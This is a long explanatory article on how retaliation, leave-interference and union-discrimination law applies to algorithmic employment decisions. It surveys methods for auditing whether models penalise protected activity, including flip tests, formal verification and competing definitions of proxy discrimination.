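A model can also learn the penalty in training without anyone asking for it. Amazon built a recruiting tool from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and the tool learned to mark down women's résumés. Engineers edited it, but Amazon could not rule out that other biases would appear, and it abandoned the project. Suppose a promotion model learns in the same way to take points off anyone with a complaint on file. Before anybody finds out, the employer can truthfully say it never decided to penalize complaints. If it keeps using the model after reading an audit that identifies the penalty, it has made a decision. An audit can therefore create the intent a plaintiff needs to prove, which gives a cautious employer a reason not to commission one.

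The employer might answer that it kept the model for its accuracy and tolerated the penalty. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) gives that answer some support. Massachusetts preferred veterans for civil service jobs, knowing that nearly all veterans were men. The Supreme Court held that the state had not discriminated intentionally, because it had adopted the preference in spite of the harm to women and not because of it. But the Massachusetts law sorted people by military service, while a model that gives weight to complaints sorts them by the protected activity. *Feeney* is therefore more useful to an employer whose formula counts total output than to one whose model uses complaints directly.

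### A motive borrowed from a supervisor

Even if nobody had a motive when the model produced its score, someone may have had one earlier. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an official who was not hostile herself but relied on people who were.

Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist. According to the opinion as reproduced by FindLaw, his supervisor, Janice Mulally, complained that his military duty strained the department and asked a colleague to help "get rid of him". In January 2004 she gave him a written warning for breaking a rule that he said did not exist. In April her superior, Michael Korenchuk, reported that Staub had left his desk without telling anyone. Staub said he had left a voicemail. Linda Buck, the head of human resources, relied on Korenchuk's report, read Staub's file and fired him.

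A jury awarded Staub $57,640 under a law that protects reservists. The appeals court in Chicago threw out the verdict because Buck had not relied entirely on the two supervisors. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends the act to lead to an adverse decision, and thereby causes that decision fairly directly. Justice Antonin Scalia warned that an employer could otherwise protect itself by isolating a personnel official from the supervisors and having the official decide from the file, and an employer that gives the file to a model is doing almost the same thing.

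Alito agreed with the result but thought the person who made the decision had to have the motive. He would have held the employer responsible if the official merely approved the supervisor's recommendation, or ignored a warning that it was biased, but not if she investigated reasonably. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) summarizes a similar argument from the Chamber's brief. The majority refused to make an investigation an automatic defense, because an investigator who relies on a biased supervisor's facts has in effect let the supervisor do the fact-finding. A manager who reviews a model's output without checking the ratings behind it has the same problem.

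*Staub* fits the resentful manager in the layoff example. With an honest rating of 4, the fastest worker would have scored 0.05 × 45 + 4 = 6.25 and kept her job. She lost it because of the manager's resentment, even though nobody who ran the formula shared it. The worker with a daily output of 1.0 would have scored only 5.5 with an honest rating and lost her job anyway, so she needs a claim that covers the missed days.

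The fastest worker still has to show that the manager intended a layoff. The Court treated a person as intending a result if he believed it was substantially certain to follow. A manager who knew the formula and the cutoff could hardly deny believing that, but a manager who did not know how the company used his ratings could. Giving managers the scoring rules would therefore make their intent easier to prove.

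A model trained on retaliatory decisions is further from the facts of *Staub*. Suppose managers passed over whistleblowers in 2018, and a model trained on those choices marks down a new whistleblower in 2026. The managers meant to harm their own subordinates, not a stranger eight years later. Scalia wrote that a foreseeable consequence is not enough, so under *Staub* the managers' motive does not extend to the new whistleblower, even though their decisions led to the harm.

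Employees have a possible way around this. The reservists' law required a "motivating factor", but Scalia conceded that a biased report might be a "causal factor" in a decision without meeting that standard. Sarbanes-Oxley requires only a contributing factor, so a whistleblower could argue that the old retaliation contributed to her low score. Alito's concurrence in *Murray* weighs against this argument, because nobody intended to treat her worse for blowing the whistle.

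The other way is negligence. In *Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service* (2016), an employee complained that a colleague had sexually harassed her, and the colleague gave the company fabricated messages that made her look like the harasser. The federal appeals court in New York held that the company could be liable for retaliation if it had negligently let his motive take effect. An employer that trains a model on decisions it knows were retaliatory also seems negligent, but in *Vasquez* a person was targeting the plaintiff. An algorithm that uses current ratings from biased customers is a closer fit. *Discrimination by Algorithm* (Cunningham-Parmeter, 2023) examines how the law treats this practice. Customers are not the employer's agents, so *Staub* does not cover them directly.

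### A neutral rule that hurts people who used a right

The employer's strongest precedent is the rest of *Raytheon*. The appeals court had ruled for Hernandez because a blanket ban on rehiring people who broke conduct rules shuts out recovered addicts. The Supreme Court said this confused disparate treatment, which requires proof that a protected trait motivated the employer, with disparate impact, which requires no proof of motive. Hernandez had raised his disparate-impact claim too late. In a disparate-treatment case, a neutral rule is a lawful reason for a decision, so the only remaining question was whether the company had really acted on its rule.

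The company had told the EEOC that it rejected Hernandez partly because it saw no evidence of successful rehabilitation, a consideration that is not part of a neutral rule about misconduct. In 2004 the appeals court held that a jury should decide the true reason for the rejection.

A formula that totals output resembles the no-rehire rule because it treats all absences alike, so an employer can cite *Raytheon* against the charge that it intentionally punished leave. But *Raytheon* does not protect every neutral rule under every statute, as the FMLA regulation on "no fault" attendance policies shows.

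### Interference with leave and union rights

The FMLA bans retaliation and, in a separate provision, forbids employers to "interfere with" the use of leave. The appeals court for the western states treats penalizing someone for past leave as interference. In *Xin Liu v. Amway* (2003), an employer gave a scientist a low evaluation and laid her off while she was on maternity leave. The court held that the employer's intent was irrelevant to an interference claim and that a jury could find that her leave had affected the evaluation. A worker whose score fell because of leave could make the same claim without proving that anyone resented the leave.

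Other appeals courts draw the line elsewhere. The one in Atlanta, for example, treats denying leave or other FMLA benefits as interference, but treats punishing someone for taking leave as retaliation, which requires intent. The Americans with Disabilities Act also bans interference. The EEOC reads that ban as going beyond retaliation to cover coercion, intimidation and threats against people who use their rights under the act, such as the right to ask for an accommodation.

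Union law has a broader interference rule, section 8(a)(1) of the National Labor Relations Act. In *NLRB v. Burnup & Sims* (1964), an employer fired two union organizers because it honestly but wrongly believed that they had threatened to use dynamite. The Supreme Court held that the employer had broken the law whatever its motive. The employer still had to know that the men were organizing, so the ruling removes the motive requirement but keeps the knowledge requirement. A security model might mistake an organizer's mass messages for data theft. If her employer knows that she is organizing and fires her for the supposed theft, its good faith would be no defense under this ruling.

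Proving a violation of Section 8(a)(3), which bans discrimination over union membership, normally requires showing hostility to unions. However, in *NLRB v. Great Dane Trailers* (1967), the Supreme Court held that no proof of a hostile motive is needed when an employer's unequal treatment is "inherently destructive" of important rights. The employer had paid vacation benefits to employees who worked during a strike and refused them to strikers. A score that deducts points for striking would be open to the same objection.

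### Bashor's case for union applicants

Bashor argues that an employer can violate section 8(a)(3) by using AI to identify and reject applicants with union ties. Her examples include résumé screeners that copy an employer's past choices, personality tests, and tools that profile applicants from their social media. Such screening predates AI tools. In the 1970s, consultants told employers to watch for people who "hold office in several outside clubs". A 2005 book quotes a Walmart store's handbook that warned against "cause-oriented" applicants and people who had earned substantially more elsewhere.

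Section 8(a)(3) gives applicants the same protection as employees. The general counsel must show that the employer was hiring, that the applicant was qualified and that hostility to unions contributed to the rejection. Bashor expects the applicant's side to argue either that the employer used AI to look for union supporters, or that the tool learned from data skewed against them. The first argument fits the law well because the search is evidence of hostility. The second is incomplete because skewed data can produce the same rejections without any hostility. The general counsel would have to show that the earlier rejections were hostile and that this hostility counts against the employer now, which is the difficulty with applying *Staub* to training data.

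The general counsel also cannot rely on unequal results alone. In *Contractors' Labor Pool v. NLRB* (2003), a construction staffing firm refused applicants whose recent pay was more than 30 percent above or below its own starting pay, a rule that excluded many union members. The federal appeals court in Washington held that section 8(a)(3) does not allow disparate-impact claims. Bashor considers the reasoning tenuous but accepts it as current law. A hiring model that marks down applicants for high previous pay could also exclude many union members, and the employer using it could raise the same defense.

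In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then the Board's general counsel, proposed a theory that avoids some of these problems. In a memo, as Bashor summarizes it, she urged the Board to find a violation whenever electronic monitoring or management by algorithm would interfere with employees' ability to engage in protected activity. An employer could defend itself by showing that the practice was narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need. Even then, it would have to tell employees what technology it used, why, and what information it obtained. Abruzzo also warned that employers and software vendors could both be liable if an algorithm screened applicants based on their protected activity.

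The memo set out a prosecutor's position and did not bind the Board. William Cowen, the acting general counsel, withdrew it in February 2025, along with many of Abruzzo's other memos. The withdrawal did not change the statute or the Board's earlier decisions, under which an employer may not use technology to discover union activity. But it led the agency's lawyers to stop pressing for the broader rule, and employees cannot bring these cases to the Board without them.

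### Disparate impact and protected activity

Disparate-impact law mostly does not cover protected activity, though it would otherwise be the natural basis for a claim against a model because it requires no motive. Title VII's disparate-impact provision, like its motivating-factor test, covers statuses such as race and sex but not retaliation. The disability law also protects a status, since it covers criteria that screen out people with disabilities. Someone whose score fell because she complained of discrimination cannot sue on the ground that the model disadvantages complainers as a group.

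Credit law is a partial exception. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lists the good-faith use of consumer credit rights alongside race and sex as a forbidden ground for discrimination. The act's regulation long allowed claims against practices that disproportionately affected people on any forbidden ground, which, as written, covered people who had disputed a bill. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove such claims from the regulation.

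Otherwise, a plaintiff has to connect the activity to a status, as the Meta plaintiffs connect taking leave to sex. Whistleblowing usually has no such connection.

The federal government has also stopped enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion on whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, report that the administration indicated in the opinion that it would no longer pursue such claims. They add that a later administration can reverse the opinion. The opinion does not repeal the statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue.

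Kim and Eisler think these claims work better against algorithms than against human decision-makers. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women who challenged the decisions of thousands of store managers could not identify a single common practice. An algorithm is one practice, and in 2025 the judge in *Mobley* described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy". A plaintiff with access to an algorithm can also run it again with altered inputs. Kim and Eisler see the main obstacle as plaintiffs' lack of access to the data. People penalized for a protected activity would need the same data, and would usually also have to prove intent or find an interference claim that fits.

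## Showing that a model ignores a piece of information

An employer can try to head off a retaliation claim by showing that its model gives the protected activity no weight. The strictest version of this claim, the invariance condition, is an equation:

f(x, activity) = f(x, no activity), for every x

Here f is the model and x is everything else the model receives about a person. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) states the same condition for features such as race and gender. The condition fails if the two sides differ for even one x.

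The output of f can be a score or a decision. Researchers who test for discrimination usually compare decisions, but comparing scores is a stronger test. With the 0.1-point deduction for whistleblowers described earlier, comparing scores reveals the penalty in the first pair of runs, while comparing decisions reveals it only for people close to the cutoff. Under the contributing-factor test, the deduction may count against the employer even when it doesn't change the decision.

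### Leaving the field out

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. If the coefficient on the complaint column is zero, changing that column cannot change the score, and anyone who can read the formula can confirm this.

The proof fails if the employer's software computes another input from the same record. Suppose the human resources system opens a case whenever someone complains, and the model also receives the number of open cases:

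score = 5 + 0.3 × sales + 0 × complaint − 0.2 × open cases

An employee who complains loses 0.2 points despite the zero weight. When two columns contain the same information, fitting the model can put the weight on either one, so a zero weight on one column is little evidence that the model ignores that information.

The employer can also delete the complaint column or enter "no complaint" for everyone. If the model already meets the invariance condition, its outputs will stay the same. Someone still has to trace where the other inputs come from.

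*On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes how a regulator could show that a bank's lending model ignores a piece of information. The bank may keep the model's inner workings private, but it has to disclose what data it collects, where the data come from and how it turns them into inputs. In one example, the bank gets permission to convert salaries from many currencies into its own internal units. During the conversion it replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women, so a salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The model has no gender column, but it can base its decisions entirely on gender. A bank could hide a record of billing disputes in the same way.

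To catch this, the regulator takes a sample of applications and recomputes the inputs from the original data. She also runs the model on the declared inputs and checks that it reproduces the bank's actual decisions. If it doesn't, the bank may be using an input it has not declared.

Their test for fairness works the same way. The regulator changes the sensitive fact in the applicant's data, recomputes the inputs by the bank's own rule and runs the model again. The decision must stay the same. In the example above, changing the complaint also changes the number of open cases, so the test detects the penalty even though the complaint's own coefficient is zero.

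Chockler and Halpern require each applicant's outcome to stay the same when the piece of information changes, in contrast to earlier causal definitions of fairness, which they say require only equal probabilities. Suppose that changing the record of a billing dispute turns 20 approvals into refusals and 20 refusals into approvals among 1,000 applicants. The approval rate stays the same, but 40 people get a different answer. Requiring equal outcomes fits retaliation law better, because an applicant whom the bank refused over a dispute has the same complaint even if the model favored someone else for disputing a bill. It is also practical for a lender, which knows every input for each applicant and does not have to estimate them.

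The regulator may allow some inputs, such as salary, even though they are related to a sensitive fact. The test then holds those inputs fixed instead of recomputing them, which can reverse the verdict. In an artificial example, a bank's software enters a low salary and low impulsivity for every woman, and a high salary and high impulsivity for every man. The model approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everybody and passes the test. If the regulator allows salary, the model fails, because changing a woman's recorded sex to male raises her impulsivity but not her salary, and the model refuses her. An auditor who writes "every other input stays the same" therefore has to specify which inputs stay the same.

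### Searching every input for a counterexample

Sometimes the model still takes the column as an input, for example when an employer bought the model from a vendor or an auditor is investigating the employer's past decisions. If the model is a neural network, inspecting its weights rarely shows whether it ignores the column, because one part of the network can cancel an effect that enters through another.

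Formal verification is a way to prove a statement about all possible inputs. A program searches for a counterexample and either finds one, proves that none exists, or gives up undecided. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, explain their method with a tiny network that makes hiring decisions. Their protected fact is gender. With a past complaint in its place (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the same numbers, the network computes:

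- a = 2 × interview score + 1.2 × years of experience + 0.5 × complaint
- b = −0.2 × interview score + 0.4 × years of experience + 0.7 × complaint
- output = 0.2 × a − b

The network replaces a or b with zero if it is negative, and it recommends hiring if the output is above zero. Interview scores run from 1 to 5 and experience from 0 to 5 years, so there are 30 possible applicants, each with and without a complaint. The program proceeds as follows:

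1. It takes all 30 applicants together and calculates a range that is certain to contain every output. Without a complaint the range is −0.2 to 2.64, and with one it is −0.8 to 2.37. Both ranges include zero, so the program cannot tell whether the decisions match.
2. It splits the applicants by the input with the most influence on the output, which is the interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the output is at least 1.49 without a complaint and at least 1.0 with one. The network hires all of these applicants either way, so the program certifies 12 of the 30 pairs.
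3. Scores of 1 to 3 remain undecided, so it splits them again. It certifies the six pairs with a score of 3 and carries on with scores of 1 and 2.

If one range is entirely above zero and the other is below it, a complaint changes the decision for every applicant in the group. The calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones but never narrower, so a certified group contains no violations. An undecided group may contain a violation or may just need another split.

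This example is small enough to check by hand. A complaint changes the decision from yes to no for six of the 30 applicants. An applicant with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience gets 0.12 without a complaint and −0.48 with one.

One of the six cases shows a limit of such proofs. For an applicant with a score of 1, no experience and a complaint, a is 2.5 and b is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the output is exactly zero and the network rejects her. But in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 0.7 − 0.2 comes out slightly less than 0.5, so the output is a tiny positive number and the network hires her. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) warns that its proofs cover the mathematical version of a classifier and not every rounding error in the running program.

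A proof also depends on how the auditor describes the possible inputs. If the description leaves out ordinary constraints, the program may report a violation for a 20-year-old with 30 years of service. If the description is too narrow, the proof may not cover some real employees.

### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Fairify, an early tool that Biswas and Rajan published in 2023, gives a network's exact equations to a general-purpose logic solver. According to Zhang and Sun's summary, it found violations in 19 of 25 classifiers, left the other six undecided and verified none.

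Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks that predict things like credit risk and income, and found at least one violation in each. Their largest network had 10,000 hidden neurons (intermediate quantities like a and b in the hiring example) but only six inputs. In less than two minutes, the program certified 97.6 percent of that network's possible inputs as fair and showed that the other 2.4 percent were unfair. On a network with 13 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, the program left 81 percent undecided after four minutes, partly because it stops splitting a small group once it has found a violation there. These percentages count combinations of inputs, not people. Most combinations may describe nobody, so the share of actual applicants covered by the fairness certificate could be very different from 97.6 percent.

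Huang and colleagues join two copies of a network, giving both the same ordinary inputs but different values of the protected fact, and search for an input on which the copies' outputs differ. They also tried the method on five networks that ignore age because every weight leading out of the age input had been set to zero. Someone reading the weights could see this at once, but the program proved it for only two of the networks within 30 minutes, both with about ten hidden neurons. An employer that wants a proof should therefore build a model that is easy to verify. Zhang and Sun propose doing this during training, by starting with a network simple enough to verify and making only updates that preserve the condition.

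Verifiers have since become much stronger at checking whether small changes to one given input, such as slightly different pixels in a photograph, can change the output. Most problems in an annual competition for these programs are of this kind. The 2026 winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main category, and the largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The invariance condition instead covers every possible x, and the benchmarks that come closest to this have few inputs. One set of control problems covers every possible state of a system, but each state consists of only two to six numbers.

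The competition also introduced a new version of its standard language for stating such problems. Unlike the old version, it can express a property of one network run on two inputs, which the invariance condition requires.

Verifiers make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the program in fourth place and one from the winner. They would eventually like to require each program to output a proof when it reports that no counterexample exists. An auditor could then check the proof instead of trusting the program.

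Some general verifiers now include a fairness check. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) tests one on two networks that predict income from census data, with 24 and 50 hidden neurons. For 87 to 89 percent of the people in the sample, the verifier certified that changing only the sensitive attribute would not change the prediction. For a yes-or-no attribute, this can also be checked by running the model twice, once with each value. The verifier is more useful when it also lets a person's other inputs vary a little, because the certificate then covers people similar to her. With the widest variation tested, the certified share fell to 22 percent for the smaller network and 27 percent for the larger one.

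Ruling out unfairness is also hard in theory. Chockler and Halpern prove that deciding whether a system is fair under their definition is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but every known method for ruling out violations takes time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case. With 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, there are 2 to the power of 1,000 combinations. They argue that this need not worry a regulator, who cares only about combinations that real applicants have and can quickly check each applicant in a sample. This is a reasonable way to run an audit, but it supports a claim only about the people in the sample, not about every possible input.

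### Flip tests on a sample

In a flip test, the auditor runs the model on pairs of inputs that differ only in the protected activity and compares the outputs. The test needs no access to the weights and works on a model of any size. One pair with different outputs disproves the invariance condition. If no pair differs, the auditor can put an upper limit on how often differences occur.

Suppose the output would change for a share p of the population the auditor samples. The chance of seeing no change in n independent pairs is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is close to 3/n when n is large. If 3,000 pairs show no change, the bound is about 0.1 percent, because 0.999^3,000 is about 5 percent.

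A rate of 0.1 percent in a workforce of 100,000 is 100 people. The auditor needs 30,000 clean pairs to lower the bound to 0.01 percent, and only testing the whole workforce could lower it to zero.

The pairs must also be independent. If an auditor takes 30 employees and makes 100 slightly different versions of each record, she has 3,000 pairs but has learned about only 30 people.

The bound applies on average to people like those in the sample. Suppose one employee in 500 works at a small overseas office, and the model penalizes complaints only there. A random sample of 3,000 will include about six people from that office. If all six pairs are clean, the upper bound for the office is 39 percent. An auditor who suspects trouble in a small group has to sample that group separately.

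Random sampling is even weaker when someone is hiding a penalty. A manager who wants to get rid of a whistleblower could add a rule that lowers the score only for that person's employee number. In a workforce of 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 has a 3 percent chance of including that person. Reading the code would expose the rule much more reliably.

Huang and colleagues found a similar gap without any deliberate hiding. For four networks trained on bank marketing data, they ran 100 rounds in which they drew 100 random records and changed each person's age at random, and they recorded no changed decisions. Yet for each network, a solver found two inputs that differed only in age and received different decisions. Random tests can miss rare changes, so a flip test that finds none supports the claim that changes are rare among people like these, but not the stronger claim that the model ignores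 age.

### Language models

In résumés and performance reviews, information about protected activity appears in free text, so deleting a column cannot remove it. An applicant can write that she "testified in a wage case", "helped colleagues organize" or "raised concerns about the accounts", and many other wordings are possible. An auditor can test only some of them, and finding no penalty for one wording does not guarantee that there is none for another.

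She also has to decide what the text would have contained without the activity. If she deletes the line "organized a union drive among 200 colleagues", she also removes evidence of leadership, and losing that evidence may lower the score. Replacing the line with "organized a charity drive among 200 colleagues" keeps the evidence but adds charity work, which the model might reward. It is safer to try several replacements and report the results for each.

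Many language models also generate text partly at random, so the same résumé can get different answers on different runs. If a model recommends an applicant in 70 percent of runs, two runs on the same résumé will disagree 42 percent of the time. A flip test in which 42 percent of the outputs change therefore does not show that the model uses the activity. The auditor first has to measure how often the output changes between runs on the same résumé.

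If she can fix the model's random numbers, she can treat them as one more input and still require equal outcomes. If the vendor does not let her fix them, she can only compare probabilities. She would need about 8,400 runs of each version of the résumé to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 70 to 68 percent.

Asking a model for its reasons doesn't show that it ignores a piece of information, because the explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe what produced the recommendation. A model might write that an applicant lacks experience, but recommend her once someone deletes the line about her whistleblowing. The flip test is better evidence than the explanation because it measures how changing the information affects the recommendation.

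Formal verification has offered little help with these models so far. Tumlin and colleagues note that their verifier does not yet handle attention, the mechanism by which most language models relate words to one another, or models that generate text one piece at a time. In a language benchmark from the 2026 competition, a separate model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that reads those numbers. For each original sentence, the verifier proves that the classifier gives the right answer throughout a region containing a set of rewordings. The proof doesn't cover the model that produces the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the region.

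An employer can instead filter out mentions of the activity before the model reads the text. But the filter has to recognize the same endless variety of wordings, and the remaining text can still act as a proxy for the activity.

### The layoff formula passes

The layoff formula from the earlier example is far simpler than a language model, since it only combines logged output with the manager's rating. It has no leave column, so the coefficient on leave is zero. Tracing the inputs shows that logged output comes from the work log, the rating comes from the manager, and no software computes either from the leave record. The invariance condition holds for every possible input, and a verifier could confirm this immediately. Flip tests would produce no changes, however many were run. The formula also meets Chockler and Halpern's definition, because changing the leave record and recomputing the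 inputs leaves both inputs the same.

Yet the worker with a daily output of 1.0 lost her job because she took leave. If an auditor changes her leave record from yes to no, her logged output and rating stay the same, and her score is still 5.1. If she had not taken leave, her logged output and rating would have been higher, and she would have scored 7.0.

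## What a proxy is and how to test for one

Flip tests and proofs of invariance usually miss a penalty that works through a proxy. They test for explicit use, and *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) notes that explicit use requires the protected fact to be an actual input.

Suppose 500 of an employer's 10,000 employees took leave this year. The employer removes the leave field from its promotion model but keeps each person's longest stretch without a log-in. That stretch is at least 20 working days for 300 of the 500 leave-takers. It is also that long for 95 of the other 9,500 employees, perhaps because they took long vacations or worked away from a computer. So 300 of the 395 people with a stretch that long, or 76 percent, took leave.

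Researchers and regulators disagree about what would make the gap a proxy. Their definitions also require different evidence:

| An input is a proxy if | What an auditor needs to check this |
|---|---|
| it is correlated with the activity | a record of who engaged in the activity |
| someone could work out the activity from it | the same record, with enough people to test small groups |
| it predicts the outcome only because of its link to the activity | the record and the outcomes in the training data |
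| part of the model both reveals the activity and influences the output | the record and the model's code |
| the activity causes it, and changing it would change the output | the model and a causal graph |

### Correlation and capacity

Some writers call any input correlated with a protected fact a proxy for it. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that a correlation depends on the population. A feature could be unrelated to race worldwide, strongly related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. Similarly, a 20-day gap in logins may indicate leave among office staff but not among warehouse staff who rarely log in.

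Defining a proxy by correlation also includes features whose link to a protected trait has little to do with the decision. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle hemoglobin allele, which is correlated with race. Using the result to predict sickle cell anemia does not make it a proxy for race, because the allele is directly relevant to the disease.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes proxy capacity from proxy use. Proxy capacity is the extent to which someone could reconstruct the protected fact from an input. Proxy use is whether the model relies on that input to the person's disadvantage. For example, a photograph of a face can reveal skin color, but a face recognition system does not necessarily use the photograph as a proxy for skin color.

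They write about European law, which rarely allows an employer to justify direct discrimination and therefore demands a very close link between a criterion and a protected group. British courts have required that everyone disadvantaged by a criterion belong to the protected group. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men, so it was direct sex discrimination. A payroll code that an employer enters only for people on parental leave would meet this standard. The 20-day gap would not, because 95 of the people who have one took no leave. This standard would therefore let an employer use an input that identifies leave-takers three times out of four.

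A softer standard needs a measure of capacity, and averages can be misleading. Weerts and colleagues show this with census data on 48,842 people. They calculate the mutual information between sex and a person's relationship to the head of the household, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). The result is only 0.271, because most of the categories, such as "own child", include many men and many women. Yet all but one of the 19,716 people listed as husbands are men.

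### Prediction that works only through the link

The sickle cell example suggests asking why an input is predictive. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) discusses the Federal Reserve's definition, under which an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome entirely through its association with the protected group.

Suppose that in the past, managers promoted 10 percent of employees who had taken no leave and 4 percent of those who had, and that a 20-day gap made no difference to the rate in either group. Overall, 5.4 percent of people with a gap were promoted, compared with 9.9 percent of everyone else. The gap predicts promotion only because people with a gap are more likely to have taken leave, so it is a proxy under this definition.

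The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) applies a related test to a credit-scoring model. The Fed's economists re-estimated the model in a "demographically neutral environment", for instance by controlling for race. If an input's weight changed, they concluded that the input had partly been a proxy for the demographic group.

Sharma objects that this definition ties proxies to a particular prediction task and ignores how strongly the input indicates group membership. Suppose that, among people who took no leave, those with a long gap were also promoted slightly less often. The gap would then help predict promotion independently of leave, so it would no longer count as a proxy, even though 76 percent of people with a long gap took leave. That may suit a lender that wants to keep any input with independent predictive value, but it suits retaliation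 law less well, because a useful input can still let a model penalize leave.

### Proxy use inside the model

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, look for proxies among a model's intermediate calculations, such as a branch of a decision tree or the sum of a few terms. They find proxy use when the result of one calculation is closely associated with the protected fact and also influences the output. They measure the association as follows:

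association = 1 − (H(C | A) + H(A | C)) / H(C, A)

Here C is the result of the calculation, A is the protected activity, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(A | C) is the uncertainty about A that remains once C is known, and H(C | A) is the uncertainty about C that remains once A is known. H(C, A) is the total uncertainty about both. The association is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. A calculation that checks for a 20-day gap scores about 0.28.

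The test measures a calculation's influence by replacing its result for one randomly chosen person with its result for another, leaving everything else alone. The influence is the probability that this changes the output.

This method can expose a proxy that doesn't show up in the outcomes. One example is based on the retailer Target, which was criticized in 2012 for using purchases to predict which customers were pregnant. Suppose a retailer's model sends ads for baby products to pregnant customers who look at its ads and to non-pregnant customers who never do. If the two groups are the right sizes, receiving the ads is unrelated to pregnancy, but one calculation inside the model still detects pregnancy and affects who gets the ads.

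The method requires the code because Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements. One is that a model should still count as using a protected fact when someone replaces the fact with an input that predicts it perfectly. The drawback of a definition based on code is that two programs that give every employee the same score can get different verdicts because their calculations are arranged differently.

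### A causal definition

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, use a causal graph. They define a proxy as something the protected fact affects, directly or indirectly, that the analyst chooses to label as a proxy. A model does not discriminate through it if, for every pair of values p and p′:

P(output | do(proxy = p)) = P(output | do(proxy = p′))

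The "do" means that someone sets the proxy to that value rather than observing it. Inputs that depend on the proxy then change with it, whereas a flip test holds them fixed.

Suppose a bank moves employees who complain to another branch, where they lose their regular customers and sell two units less. Its model computes:

score = 5 + 0.3 × sales + 0.6 × transfer

A transfer lowers an employee's score by 0.6 points through lower sales and raises it by 0.6 points through the transfer field. The total effect is zero, so the model passes. Datta and colleagues' method would flag the transfer field if transfers were closely associated with complaints, because the field influences the score. Deleting the field would satisfy that method but would lower every transferred employee's score by 0.6 points.

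The causal definition gives a better answer in this case, but it has two weaknesses. First, it covers only consequences of the activity. Medical claims from before a leave can help predict it, but the leave did not cause them, so the definition does not count them as proxies, even though an employer could use them to mark down people who are likely to take leave. Second, the result depends on which quantities the analyst labels as proxies. If complaining lowers a manager's rating and the analyst does not label the rating as a proxy, the test ignores the effect of complaining through that rating.

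### Sharma's test for concentrated groups

In November 2026 Sharma proposed a capacity test that looks for the part of a feature where the protected group is most concentrated. He works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that paid for the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

The test has four steps:

1. Divide the values of the feature into regions. Each category can be a region, and a numerical feature can be split into ten groups of equal size.
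2. Calculate the share of people in each region who belong to the protected group.
3. Take the highest share.
4. Call the feature a proxy if that share is at least T.

The threshold is T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ), where π is the base rate (the group's share of the whole population) and B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires. A region's strength of evidence is the share of the group that falls in it divided by the share of everyone else that does. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of membership before seeing the evidence, π / (1 − π), by B to get the odds afterwards.

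In the leave example, 5 percent of employees took leave. A 20-day gap occurs for 60 percent of them and 1 percent of the others, so B is 60. Putting 60 and 0.05 into the formula gives 3 / 3.95, or 76 percent, which matches the direct count of 300 out of 395. If the auditor requires a B of 19, as Sharma does in most of his experiments, T is 0.95 / 1.9, or 50 percent, and the feature is a proxy because 76 percent exceeds T.

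A fixed threshold would treat groups differently depending on their size. A required share of 95 percent corresponds to a B of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3 percent. For leave-takers, who make up 5 percent, the required B would be 361, so the log-in gap would pass easily.

The size of the regions can also change the result. If the auditor splits employees into ten equal groups by their longest gap, the top group of 1,000 contains the 395 people with a gap of 20 days or more and 605 with shorter gaps. If leave is no more common among those 605 than among everyone else with a gap under 20 days, only about 31 percent of the top group took leave, and the feature passes.

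Smaller regions create the opposite problem because they can reach a high share by chance, especially when the activity is rare. With 12 whistleblowers among 10,000 employees and a B of 19, T is 2.2 percent, so a region of 30 people exceeds it with just one whistleblower. Sharma therefore recommends comparing T with the lower end of an interval around the share. For one person in 30, that lower end is about 0.6 percent.

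The auditor also has to know who belongs to the group. Lenders often estimate race from names and addresses, which can make a group look less concentrated in a region than it is. In one of Sharma's examples, a region where 95 percent of people belong to the group appears to have only 86 percent, so he lowers the threshold to compensate. Employers normally have records of leave and formal complaints, but an auditor looking for proxies for union organizing might face the same difficulty.

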